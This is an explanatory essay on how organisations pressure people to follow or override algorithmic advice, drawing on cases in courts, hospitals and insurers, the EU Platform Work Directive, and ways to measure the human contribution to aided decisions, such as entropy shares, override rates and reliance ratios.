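In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, the software removed options instead of penalizing people for choosing them. It greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe and gave people up to seven seconds to pick from the rest. People left with one action felt less responsible for the final crash than those left with two, four or six.

Since no action could have prevented that crash, people's feelings seem to have depended on whether they appeared to have a choice. A deployer could exploit this by leaving a second button on the screen that has no effect, and Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to do so.

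People in the single-action group accepted less responsibility themselves but did not shift it to the developer, whose responsibility all four groups rated about the same. The findings on the AI's responsibility are less clear, because the paper's abstract reports no change but its results include a difference between the groups with one and six actions.

Limiting people's options can be worthwhile if it prevents accidents, but in this experiment it improved accuracy only when it left them no choice. Faas and colleagues ask whether the law should require human oversight in such cases. The human adds little, other than being someone to blame, if the software can reliably remove every wrong action.

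In Poland's public employment offices, some managers prohibited advisers from changing the category an algorithm had given a job seeker, although the rules allowed it. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, reported that advisers changed the category in fewer than 1% of cases. That figure alone doesn't show that advisers were afraid to disagree, since they may have thought the categories were usually right or had no time to consider them. But an adviser whose manager had prohibited changes could make one only by disobeying, so it would be unfair to tell her afterwards that the software had let her choose.

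### Extra paperwork and approval

Some Chinese courts use software that compares a judge's draft decision with past judgments in similar cases and warns the judge if the draft departs too far from them. In some of these courts the warning also goes to the judge's superiors. *Automating Fairness?* (Stern, Liebman and colleagues, 2021) describes these systems. In 2022 the South China Morning Post, citing an article by an official of the Supreme People's Court, reported that judges had to consult the courts' AI system in every case and explain in writing if they rejected its recommendation. Later that year the same court issued an opinion that AI output is for reference only and that judges may decide whether to use it.

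There is a good reason for such warnings. Two people who commit the same crime in the same circumstances should get similar sentences, and an unusual sentence is sometimes a sign of bribery or carelessness. Asking a judge for reasons is also a mild demand, since giving reasons is already part of a judge's job.

The demand becomes a penalty when only the judge who departs has to meet it, and when the person who receives the warning has influence over her career. This is close to version C of the burglary case, in which the judge must justify every departure from the score but never has to justify following it. There is little public evidence of how often a warning changes a Chinese judge's mind or leads to discipline, so the strength of the pressure is uncertain. The pressure could also grow over time, because if judges respond to warnings by moving towards the usual sentence, the range of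 past sentences will narrow and smaller departures will trigger warnings.

Requiring approval to override the system is more burdensome than requiring a written explanation, because the advised person needs someone else's time and consent. It also changes who decides. If a nurse needs a doctor's agreement to reject an alert, the nurse can only request an override, and the decision is the doctor's. If the doctor refuses, the nurse should not be held responsible for the refusal.

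### Performance targets

A target leaves people formally free in each decision but penalises them for departing from the system's advice too often. The best-known example is an allegation in a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer. Its subsidiary naviHealth built nH Predict, which compares a patient with about six million others in a database and estimates how many days of care the patient should need after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs accuse the company of using the tool to cut off care for older people in its Medicare Advantage plans, private versions of the public Medicare insurance. Payerchin (2023), in *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says*, reported that the class action could involve thousands of people in 21 states.

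The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. The insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (2026), published by HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1 per cent of the days the tool projected. Staff who missed the target allegedly risked discipline, whatever the patient's doctor advised.

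A margin of 1 per cent would leave almost no room for judgement, since it comes to less than five hours on a projected stay of 20 days. If the target applied to an employee's average instead, an employee with 50 patients, each projected to stay 20 days, would have 10 spare days to share among them. If a single patient needed two more weeks, the employee would have to send others home sooner to meet the target.

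UnitedHealth denies the central claim and has said that the lawsuit has no merit. It has said that it does not use the tool to make coverage decisions, that the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need, and that the company decides coverage under Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. Even if the tool only advises, that does not answer the allegation about targets, because a company can leave the formal decision to people and still measure them by how closely they follow the tool.

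In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims in the case but allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. By late September 2026 the company had been ordered to hand over internal information, but no court had decided whether the allegations about staff were true. Humana, another insurer that used nH Predict, faces a similar class action.

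The lawsuit's most quoted figure, a 90 per cent error rate, is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the share of wrong denials overall could be much lower. HEALTH CARE un-covered also cites federal investigators who found that insurers reversed 97 per cent of appealed nursing-home denials when naviHealth had processed the request. That figure has the same limitation, but it would have given any manager a strong reason to ask whether staff were free to correct the estimates.

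If the allegations are true, an employee who ended a patient's care to meet her target had some control over what she did, like the judge in version C. She could have missed the target and accepted the consequences. But the people who set the target would deserve more of the blame, since they would have decided in advance how much disagreement to tolerate, without seeing any of the patients.

### Discipline

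Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, received an alert that one of her patients had sepsis. She was sure that the alert was wrong and that the algorithm had not allowed for his leukaemia. By her account in Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report from June 2023, nurses had to follow a protocol after an alert. She could override it only with a doctor's approval, and could face discipline if she turned out to be wrong. She drew the patient's blood, which exposed him to a risk of infection and could add to his costs, and the test was negative.

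The hospital disputed this description. It told the Journal that it recommends the protocol but does not require it, and that a nurse who strongly disagrees with an alert should use her clinical judgement and contact the doctor. It also said that nurses do not face discipline for overriding an algorithm unless they do something "blatantly against standards of care".

That exception may explain how both accounts could be sincere. If a hospital treats its sepsis protocol as the standard of care, a nurse who skips the blood test might reasonably fear that she falls under the exception. A written policy that allows disagreement does little if people don't know about it or don't believe it. Some philosophers think a person who wrongly believes she has no alternative has an excuse if the mistake isn't her fault. Here the hospital was in the best position to prevent the mistake, for example by telling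 nurses in advance which overrides it would accept.

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026) adds that Beebe represents the California Nurses Association at UC Davis. Her union role gives her an interest in the dispute, but it also makes her better placed than most nurses to know the rules. She later complained about BioButton, a chest sensor that sent vague alerts about changes in vital signs. She felt managers saw nurses who asked questions as resistant to technology. The hospital stopped using the sensor after a trial of about a year and said its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring.

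At a hospital in Nevada, an AI system flagged an elderly woman with very low blood pressure for sepsis, and the senior nurse on duty told another nurse, Adam Hart, to give her intravenous fluids. Hart had noticed a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. He refused, warning that her kidneys were failing and the fluid could end up in her lungs. The senior nurse repeated the order because of the alert, and Hart refused again. A doctor who overheard them prescribed a drug that raised the patient's blood pressure without adding fluid. The hospital would not comment on the case but said that AI supports its staff's judgement and does not replace it.

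Hart had information from the bedside, 14 years of experience and a clear reason to refuse, so he was judging for himself. But his refusal succeeded because a doctor happened to be within earshot. A less confident nurse might have given the fluids, and it would be hard to blame her as much as the person who turned the alert into an order. Hart's case also shows that pressure can come from a colleague who is following the system herself and doesn't want to punish anyone.

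Two union surveys suggest that such conflicts are common, though neither can establish how common. In the first, by National Nurses United, about 24 per cent of 1,042 registered nurses said that AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were against their patients' interests. Of that group, 17 per cent said they could override the algorithm, 31 per cent said they could not, and 34 per cent said they needed permission from a doctor or supervisor. So about 160 of the nurses surveyed reported that they had experienced such a conflict and could not override the system on their own.

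The second survey covered 2,300 nurses. *AI is making nurses second-guess their expertise* (Nogueira and Gleason, 2026), an opinion piece, reports that 69 per cent of those who worked where AI heavily directed care said it routinely contradicted what they knew to be right. Most could not override it. Unions that campaign for limits on AI have a stake in such findings, and nurses with complaints may be more likely to respond. The surveys also can't show whether the nurses or the algorithms were right. They are better evidence of whether nurses needed permission to override an algorithm, because a nurse usually knows whether she has to ask.

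### Heavier blame for an override that goes wrong

A professional might fear a lawsuit even if her employer would never discipline her. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested how potential jurors would judge a doctor who accepted or rejected treatment advice from an AI system. In the study, 2,000 American adults read about a case in which the advice was either standard care or something unusual, and the patient came to harm. They then judged whether the doctor's decision had been reasonable.

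When the system advised standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably if he followed the advice. This result alone doesn't show whether they favoured him for following the system or for giving standard care, because he did both. When the system advised unusual care, a doctor who rejected the advice gave standard care, which should have protected him, but participants judged him no more favourably than a doctor who accepted it. Following the system's advice seems to have counted in a doctor's favour in itself, enough to offset the departure from standard care.

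In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) had participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer and was sued by the patient. In some versions an AI system had also missed the condition, in others the system had flagged it, and in others there was no AI. For the brain bleed, about half of the participants sided with the patient when the AI had also missed it, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI had flagged it. A radiologist whose error matched the AI's did no better than one who had worked without AI. Participants tended to be more lenient when they also learned how often the AI was wrong.

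Some of this extra blame is fair, because a specific warning gives a radiologist more reason to look again. But the participants knew that the patient had a bleed, and the radiologist had to decide without knowing that. If the system raises ten false alarms for every real finding, a careful radiologist will reject most of its alarms, and jurors will hear only about the one she should have accepted. That is presumably why information about error rates helped. Neither study used real juries, who hear experts and argue with one another, so the size of the effect in court is unknown. Even so, the expectation of extra blame may influence professionals.

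People are discouraged from disagreeing with a system when the penalty for wrongly overriding it is larger than the penalty for wrongly following it. Suppose a nurse thinks the probability that an alert is wrong is *p*. She faces a penalty of *D* if she overrides a correct alert and *F* if she follows a wrong one. Her expected penalty is (1 − *p*) × *D* if she overrides and *p* × *F* if she follows, so overriding is safer for her only if *p* is greater than *D* / (*D* + *F*).

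If the penalties for a mistaken override and for following a wrong alert are equal, she is better off overriding whenever she thinks the alert is more likely wrong than right. If the penalty for a mistaken override is four times as large, she has to be more than 80 per cent sure that the alert is wrong. If there is no penalty for following a wrong alert, as in Beebe's account, overriding is never safer for her, however confident she is. A rule that punishes only mistaken overrides therefore discourages correct ones too, because nobody knows at the time whether an override is mistaken. A judge who releases a defendant despite a "high risk" score faces a similar imbalance.

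Missing a case of sepsis is far worse for the patient than taking blood needlessly, so a nurse should be very sure before she dismisses an alert. The same reasoning favours testing as a precaution whether the suspicion comes from software, a colleague or the patient's daughter. It doesn't justify treating a nurse's mistake as more serious because she disagreed with the software.

### Protection for people who override

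The European Union's Platform Work Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2831*) contains a rare legal protection for people who override automated decisions. It covers companies such as Uber and Deliveroo, which use software to assign work, set pay and suspend accounts. Article 10(2) requires these companies to have enough staff to oversee the effects of individual decisions that automated systems take or support. The staff must have the competence, training and authority to do this, including the authority to override the system, and must "enjoy protection from dismissal or its equivalent, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment" when they exercise their functions.

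The last phrase, "other adverse treatment", is important because few employers would openly dismiss someone for an override. It could plausibly include a lost bonus or a worse shift, in which case the rule would cover some performance targets. But Article 10 has no rule on who must prove why an employee lost her bonus. If a manager blamed an overseer's slow work, she might struggle to show that her overrides were the real reason.

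The protection also covers only people whom the company has charged with oversight and evaluation. Article 10(5) requires a human to take any decision to suspend or end a worker's account, and Article 11 requires a contact person who can explain decisions to the worker, but neither article repeats the protection from dismissal. A manager who rejects the system's advice to close a driver's account may therefore need to show that she was exercising an oversight function at the time. The directive does not cover nurses, judges or bank staff.

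A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, and member states had to pass theirs by 2 December 2026. Most missed the deadline. Human Rights Watch, in *EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections* (2026), reported that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so by late November, and that eight countries had not even published a draft. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, wrote on the day before the deadline that about half of the other 24 were debating legislation but that few were likely to finish in time. (Simet also works for Human Rights Watch, so the two reports are not independent.)

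Germany was among the eight. In September, its government was not planning to extend the rules beyond platform work, according to *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026), a notice from Eurofound, the EU's agency for living and working conditions. On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", The Brussels Times reported in *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*.

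The Commission can now take late countries to the EU's Court of Justice, which can fine them. In 2025 the court fined Germany €34 million for its delay in implementing another directive, on whistle-blowers. Such fines put pressure on governments but do not help an individual employee in the meantime. A person generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private employer, so an overseer at a delivery company in a late country still depends on ordinary employment law if she is dismissed for overriding the system.

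### Who has to justify a decision

Even an employer who punishes nobody may ask for reasons only from people who disagree with the system, and philosophers of medicine have debated whether that is right. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, give the main argument for treating disagreement differently from agreement. Two doctors who disagree about a diagnosis can exchange reasons until one persuades the other or both see that they need another test. When they agree, each has good grounds for more confidence. The doctor in charge therefore owes a justification if she departs from a colleague's opinion but not if the colleague confirms hers.

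An AI system that takes the colleague's place can't exchange reasons with her. If it contradicts her, she can't tell why, just as Herbert, the hiring manager, couldn't tell why the software had left April out. She bears the burden of proof but has no way to meet it. Kempt and Nagel compare her to a doctor whose colleague gives a different diagnosis and dies before explaining it. They would not let that doctor simply adopt the colleague's view, however good his record was.

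They propose a "rule of disagreement", under which a doctor must consult another human doctor if the system contradicts her initial diagnosis. If the system agrees, she needs to do nothing more. They hope to gain much of the benefit of AI while ensuring that a human supports every contested diagnosis with reasons.

Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, reply that agreement needs a justification too. Two doctors can reach the same diagnosis for different reasons or by coincidence, and only an exchange of reasons can show that they really agree. The same is true of a doctor and an AI system, but they cannot exchange reasons. The doctor should be able to say why she treats the system's output as confirmation. If the rule of disagreement is sound, they argue, doctors would also need a second human opinion when the system agrees with them. That would use up all the time the system is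 meant to save, which they see as a considerable reason to reject the rule.

Each side's argument holds in a different kind of workplace. In the earlier example, the system is right in 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases, the official is right in 70, and their mistakes are unrelated. The table compares an official who judges each case for herself with one who copies the system.

| | Agree and right | Agree and wrong | Disagree |
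|---|---|---|---|
| She judges independently | 63 | 3 | 34 |
| She copies the system | 90 | 10 | 0 |

If she judges independently, she and the system are right in 63 of the 66 cases in which they agree, or about 95 per cent. Agreement is then good evidence, as Kempt and Nagel say, and an organisation with little time for review should spend it on the disagreements. If she copies the system, agreement adds no evidence, and all ten errors are in cases that nobody has to justify. An organisation that examined only overrides would then have none to examine, so it would miss all ten errors and might conclude that everything was going well.

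Kempt and Nagel can answer that their rule begins with the doctor's own initial diagnosis, which makes copying less likely. That is fair if she records her diagnosis before seeing the system's. But the rule also gives her a reason to avoid disagreement. If a second opinion means finding a busy colleague and keeping the patient waiting, she may decide that the system's diagnosis was close enough to hers. Whether the rule supports or penalises her depends largely on whether the hospital supplies the second doctor promptly.

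In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) also criticize the idea that one side has to win a disagreement. They imagine a 75-year-old patient with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. The system recommends a full course of blood thinners, but the doctor prefers to monitor the patient, who is stable and afraid of bleeding again. The system's advice might lead the doctor to reconsider and prescribe a short course, which neither had suggested at first. Consulting a second doctor might delay urgent treatment or add a third opinion.

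The example also shows a weakness in counting overrides. Software that lets a doctor record only "accepted" or "rejected" would class the short course as a rejection, even though the advice had changed her mind. A hospital that penalised rejections would then penalise her as much for taking the advice seriously as for ignoring it.

### Consequences for careless overrides

Some overrides are careless, and an employer must be able to respond to them. Pozzi and colleagues mention the 2015 crash of the Smiler, a roller coaster at the British theme park Alton Towers, which seriously injured five people after staff overruled a computerised safety system. If nobody could face consequences for overriding a system, its protection would depend entirely on the care of whoever was on duty.

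An employer can punish carelessness without punishing disagreement if it judges all decisions by the same standard, whether they follow the system's advice or reject it. The standard might be whether the person looked at the available evidence and had a sensible reason for what she did. A nurse who dismisses an alert without examining the patient has been careless, and so has a nurse who gives a dangerous treatment because of an alert without examining the patient. If the hospital disciplines only the first, it is penalising disagreement. One useful test is to ask whether the same conduct would have had the same consequences for the employee if the system had given the opposite advice.

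Holding overrides and agreements to the same standard isn't enough if the employer mostly reviews overrides. Suppose an official makes 1,000 decisions a year, of which 50 are overrides, and her manager reviews every override but only 5 per cent of the rest. The manager will find every careless override but only about one in twenty careless agreements. Even if the formal penalty is the same for both, she has a strong reason to agree with the system when in doubt. Reviewing a random sample of all her decisions would remove that incentive and answer Jongsma and Sand's concern about time, because nobody would have to justify every agreement.

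It would help if the reviewers assessed her reasons before learning what the system had advised, because they might otherwise be tempted to treat its answer as correct. They should also judge her on the information she had at the time, since a careful decision can turn out badly.

An employer can study overrides closely for training and still base discipline on the random sample. When the system is much better than the staff, most overrides are mistakes, so reviewing them finds far more errors per hour than giving every decision equal review. In the table's example, the official who judges independently is wrong in 27 of the 34 cases in which she disagrees with the system, and in only 3 of the 66 in which she agrees. Studying overrides could also show which of them tend to be right and where the system needs correction. Staff would need to trust that this study was separate from discipline,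 which is more likely if different people carry out the two reviews.

Sometimes even this is too permissive, because a mistaken override could do so much damage. An employer may then reasonably require two people to approve an override, or forbid overrides altogether. For instance, a hospital could forbid nurses to dismiss a sepsis alert alone, which might save lives. The hospital would then have decided to test on the nurse's behalf, so if the alert was false, the hospital should explain the needless blood test to the patient.

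## Measuring how much the human contributed

Most deployers can look up what their system advised in each case and what the official then decided. With enough cases, these records show how closely the official's decisions followed the advice. Douer and Meyer (2018) used this idea in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* to quantify causal responsibility. They demonstrated the model on autonomous weapons, which raise particular public concern. Governments had responded by promising to keep a human involved, but the analysis suggested that a person's share of causal responsibility is often low even when they formally have major functions.

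If an outsider could predict nearly all of a judge's decisions from a risk score, her court should be able to explain why. However, a measure of how much the judge contributed can't establish whether anyone deserves blame.

### Entropy

The measure uses entropy, which the mathematician Claude Shannon introduced as a measure of uncertainty. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, the most that anything with two possible results can have. A coin that lands heads 95 per cent of the time has an entropy of only 0.29 bits, since anyone who bets on heads will nearly always win. A two-headed coin has none. For a choice between two options, one of which a person picks with probability *p*, the formula is:

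H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

Let X be the human's choice and Y the system's output. H(X) is an outsider's uncertainty about her choice when he knows only how often she picks each option. H(X|Y) is the uncertainty he still has, on average, after he sees the system's output. Her share of responsibility is the fraction of the uncertainty that remains:

Resp = H(X|Y) / H(X)

If the system's output tells him exactly what she will do, the share is 0. If it tells him nothing, the share is 1.

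Suppose a tool flags 400 of 1,000 defendants as high risk, and a judge decides whom to detain before trial.

| | Detained | Released | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 380 | 20 | 400 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 570 | 600 |
| All | 410 | 590 | 1,000 |

She detains 41 per cent of all defendants, so H(X) is about 0.98 bits. She detains 95 per cent of those the tool flags and 5 per cent of the rest. In both groups, her decisions are as predictable as a coin that lands heads 95 per cent of the time, so H(X|Y) is about 0.29 bits. Dividing H(X|Y) by H(X) gives her a share of about 0.29.

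The numerator also equals the joint entropy H(X,Y), the uncertainty about her choice and the system's output together, minus H(Y). The preprint of *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* has a misprint that subtracts H(X) instead. The misprint hardly changes the result for this judge, but it can produce an impossible share. For a judge who detained only 10 of the flagged defendants and nobody else, it gives a share of about 12, when the maximum is 1.

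The judge's share is 0.29 even though she departed from the tool in only 50 of the 1,000 cases, because entropy rises steeply when someone becomes even slightly unpredictable. The share doesn't mean that she made 29 per cent of the decisions or should bear 29 per cent of the blame. The calculation also assumes that neither the judge's behaviour nor the tool's changes during the period. If the developer updates the tool in June, a share calculated for the whole year mixes two working relationships.

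### An experiment with rectangles

Douer and Meyer tested the measure on 60 students at Tel Aviv University, who played quality inspectors in a factory. On each trial, the student saw a rectangle on a screen and had to accept it as intact or reject it as defective. Defective items were longer on average, but the lengths overlapped, so nobody could be right every time. A red or green light showed how an automated system had classified the same item. Students gained a point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item, and lost two for accepting a defective one. After every trial, they learned whether they had been right.

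The researchers controlled how good each student could be by changing how much the lengths of defective and intact items overlapped. They measured ability as the gap between the two average lengths, in standard deviations. The gap was 1 for half of the students, which made the task hard, and 2.3 for the others. Every student worked with two systems, one at each of these levels. The weaker system classified 69 per cent of items correctly and the stronger 87 per cent.

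For each pairing, the researchers calculated the share a student would have if she combined her own observations with the light as well as possible. They compared it with the share she actually had.

| Student | System | Share in theory | Share in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% |

The theory's predictions were generally accurate except when weak students worked with the strong system. These students should have followed the light almost every time, but they did not. Student and system together had an ability of 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the system alone, so the students would have scored better by always copying the light. Douer and Meyer attribute this to students overestimating their own ability.

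These students contributed more than they should have, which made the results worse. A high human share is therefore not proof of good oversight, since a deployer could raise it by encouraging its least able staff to overrule its best system.

The students were fairly good at judging how much they contributed. On a scale from 1 to 7, the weak students rated their own responsibility at 4.3 with the weak system and 2.5 with the strong one. But the students had constant feedback. Judges and recruiters get almost none, so their estimates are likely to be less reliable.

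The theory also makes a less obvious prediction, which Douer and Meyer set out to test on 30 more students. Suppose a weak inspector works with a strong system set to raise the alarm at the slightest sign of a defect. The system misses almost no defects but flags 65 per cent of intact items. Her theoretical share rises from 12 to 73 per cent, although the system distinguishes defective from intact items as well as before. Only about half of the alarms are correct, so she has to do much of the sorting herself. Hospital alarms that are cautious by design may similarly leave nurses with a large share of the work and little ability to do it well.

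### A single decision that went wrong

An average over hundreds of cases is little use to an inquiry into one of them. Douer and Meyer (2023) propose two measures for a single past event: the human's share in forming the information behind the decision, and how reasonable their action was given that information.

Their numerical example is abstract, but we can read it as a fraud alert. One in five of the transactions that a bank employee checks is fraudulent. The bank's system flags 69 per cent of the frauds and 7 per cent of the honest transactions. It flags one transaction, and on that evidence alone the probability of fraud is about 72 per cent. On the evidence of the employee's own checks alone, the probability would be 1 per cent. Someone who combined both sources correctly would put it at 8 per cent.

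To find the employee's share, the researchers measure how far this combined estimate is from the system's estimate and from her own. They use the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The combined estimate is 0.58 from the system's and 0.16 from hers. Her share is 0.58 divided by the sum of the two distances, or about 79 per cent. She supplied most of the information, even though the system is generally better than she is at detecting fraud.

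The employee lets the transaction through, and it turns out to be fraudulent. To judge whether this was reasonable, the researchers put a value on each result: 10 for a correct decision, −10 for blocking an honest transaction and −20 for missing a fraud. With an 8 per cent chance of fraud, letting it through has an expected value of 7.6 and blocking it −8.4. The measure of reasonableness is:

e^(expected value of what she did) / e^(expected value of the best option)

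She scores 1 because she chose the best option, while blocking the transaction would have scored almost 0. Her decision was entirely reasonable, even though decisions like it go wrong 8 per cent of the time. Scoring it this way helps to correct for hindsight.

The measures also distinguish the two versions of the burglary case. In version B, where the judge had only the score, her share in the information would be close to zero, and following the score would probably count as reasonable. In version A she also had the file. If the file supported probation clearly enough, her share would be large and her decision unreasonable.

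In version C the answer depends on whose interests we count. Douer and Meyer calculate reasonableness from the human's own costs and benefits. If these include trouble with her superior, following a score she distrusts could be reasonable, though it would not be if we counted only the interests of the defendant and the public. An inquiry should judge the decision by the interests of the defendant and the public, and use her own costs and benefits to find out what pressure the court put on her.

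A more technical problem with the reasonableness score is that it depends on the units used for the values. Dividing every value in the fraud example by ten doesn't change the situation, but it raises the score for blocking the transaction from almost 0 to about 0.2. The best option always scores 1, whatever the units, so the score is safest for checking whether someone chose the best option.

Both measures need numbers that an inquiry will often lack. A bank may know how often its alerts are wrong, but nobody can say exactly what probability a judge's reading of a file supports. The calculation of her share also assumes that she combines the evidence perfectly, so it shows what the evidence should have contributed, which may differ from how she actually weighed it.

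### Coin tosses and independent agreement

A judge who tosses a coin for each defendant scores 1 on the entropy measure, the highest possible share, because the tool's output doesn't help predict how the coin will land. In a sense the score is right, because the tool had no influence and she would have to answer for using a coin. But the score isn't evidence that she considered anyone's case.

A careful official can score low even if she never looks at the system's output. The official in the earlier example is right in 70 of 100 yes-or-no cases and works beside a system that is right in 90. Suppose she never looks at its output, their mistakes are unrelated, and half of the correct answers are yes. She then scores 0.92. Under the same conditions, an official who is right in 95 of 100 cases would score only 0.58, because she and the system are both usually right and therefore usually agree.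 If both were always right, she would score 0.

The measure captures only what a person adds beyond what the system's output already predicts. That is sensible for an engineer deciding whether to add a human to the process, but it is a poor guide to whether the person judged independently, because someone who reaches the system's conclusions on her own can score as low as someone who copies them. The judge with a share of 0.29 might have read every file and agreed with the tool in 950 cases, or she might have followed the tool and departed from it arbitrarily 50 times.

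### Why override rates mislead

Override rates are much easier to calculate than entropy, and organisations often use them as evidence of human control, but they have the same weakness. Suppose 100 of the tool's 1,000 recommendations were wrong. If the judge chose her 50 overrides at random, about 5 would correct an error and about 45 would replace a correct recommendation with a wrong decision. The number of correct decisions would fall from 900 to 860.

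Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, work out the range of accuracy possible at any given override rate. If a tool is right 90 per cent of the time and a judge overrides it in 5 per cent of cases, the final decisions could be anywhere from 85 to 95 per cent correct, depending on which recommendations she rejects. We can't tell from the override rate alone whether she made the decisions more or less accurate than the tool's recommendations.

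Their analysis does show when an override rate is too high. A judge who overrides more than 200 of the 1,000 recommendations must do worse than the tool alone, because even if she catches all 100 errors, she also rejects more than 100 sound recommendations. If she can't tell good advice from bad, every extra override lowers the expected number of correct decisions, as long as the tool is right more often than not. A regulator that set a minimum override rate to prove that officials were thinking could easily make their decisions worse.

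A very low rate, like the one in the Polish employment offices, is just as ambiguous. To explain it, someone has to find out what the staff would have decided without the system.

### Comparing a first view with the final decision

The most direct way to find out is to ask the advised person for her own answer before she sees the advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, build two measures on this. They leave aside cases in which her first answer matches the advice, because nobody can tell from those whether she relied on the system or on herself. The measures cover the disagreements:

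- *Relative AI reliance*: of the cases in which she was wrong at first and the advice was right, the share in which she switched to the right answer.
- *Relative self-reliance*: of the cases in which she was right at first and the advice was wrong, the share in which she kept her answer.

An official who always switches scores 100 per cent on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance, and one who never switches scores the reverse. An official who settles every disagreement by tossing a coin scores about 50 per cent on both, so these measures reveal coin-tossing, which the entropy measure rates very highly.

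A person can score fairly well on both measures and still make fewer correct decisions than the system alone. In the earlier example, the official was wrong and the system right in 27 of 100 cases, and the reverse was true in 7. Suppose she switches to the system's answer in 20 of the 27 and keeps her own in 5 of the 7. Her relative AI reliance is 74 per cent and her relative self-reliance 71 per cent. With the 63 cases in which both were right from the start, she makes 88 correct decisions, compared with 90 for the system alone.

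For this reason, Schemmer and colleagues call reliance "appropriate" only if the person and the system together do better than either would alone. This demanding standard measures performance, not responsibility. An official with 88 correct decisions may have judged every case independently. A deployer can use the standard to decide whether to keep her in the process, but the two ratios are better evidence of whether she can use her own view to test the advice.

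In their experiment, 200 people tried to tell real hotel reviews from fake ones. They classified each of 16 reviews, saw an AI system's answer, and could then change their own. The researchers chose the reviews so that half of the advice was wrong. Some participants also saw which words had influenced the system. These explanations raised relative AI reliance from 30 to 39 per cent, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Relative self-reliance was 72 per cent without explanations and 69 per cent with them, which was not a significant difference. Neither group achieved appropriate reliance as the researchers defined it.

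On their own, the participants were right only about 55 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. The 72 per cent is therefore weak evidence of judgement, because a person who guesses correctly and keeps that answer gets the same credit as one who spotted the fake. A deployer should check how accurate its staff are without the system before treating high self-reliance as reassuring.

Reporting both ratios also prevents the common mistake of counting greater obedience as better judgement. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance but lowered relative self-reliance. They seem to have made people more likely to follow both good and bad advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another.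 But people overrode wrong advice in 40.0 per cent of cases without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, which was not a significant difference. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people recognise errors.

Most evidence of this kind comes from people with little at stake. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance, 20 of which used lay participants. It also points out that two popular statistics, how often people agree with the advice and how often they switch to it, don't show whether they were right to do so.

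Recording a first view has drawbacks as a test. Schoeffer and colleagues note that people may become anchored to an answer once they have given it, so the procedure can make them look more independent than they are in ordinary work. The two ratios also require a correct answer for comparison, and there may not be one for a decision such as a criminal sentence.

The record can also fail to show why someone changed her mind. In version A of the burglary case, the judge leans towards probation and then follows the score because she trusts it. In version C, she might leave the same record but follow the score because she fears her superior. A reader could use a log of first views to tell versions A and C from version B, where the judge had no basis for a view, but not to tell A from C.

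### Showing the advice at random

Another way to learn what people would have done without the advice is to withhold it in some cases, chosen at random. A court in Dane County, Wisconsin, did this with a risk score. Random selection should make the two groups of cases alike in every other way, so any systematic difference between the decisions is the effect of showing the advice.

Suppose our judge sees the score for 1,000 defendants and doesn't see it for another 1,000, with 400 high-risk defendants in each group. When she sees the score, she detains 380 of the 400. If she also detains about 380 when the score is hidden, the tool has little effect on her decisions, and a low entropy score would have understated her contribution. If she detains only 200 without it, seeing the score led to 180 extra detentions, though her override rate would be the same as in the first case.

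This test needs no correct answers, so it suits courts well. The judge also doesn't have to commit to a first view, so there is no anchoring. But the test only reveals averages. It can show that the score changed about 180 decisions but not which ones, so a particular defendant can't learn from it whether he would have gone home without the score. It also can't show whether the changes were improvements, or whether the judge made them out of conviction or fear.

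Comparing decisions made with and without the advice means withholding it in some cases, which may harm the people in those cases if the advice is useful. This objection is weakest when the tool is new and nobody knows yet whether it helps. Waiting may also make the comparison less accurate, because a judge who has used a score for ten years may no longer decide as she would have if she had never used it.

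Researchers can combine both approaches by having the same people work with and without the system. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a randomised study by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians diagnosed torn knee ligaments from scans under both conditions. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance. The researchers could not have separated those errors from the ones the clinicians would have made anyway by counting overrides.

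### Inserting known errors

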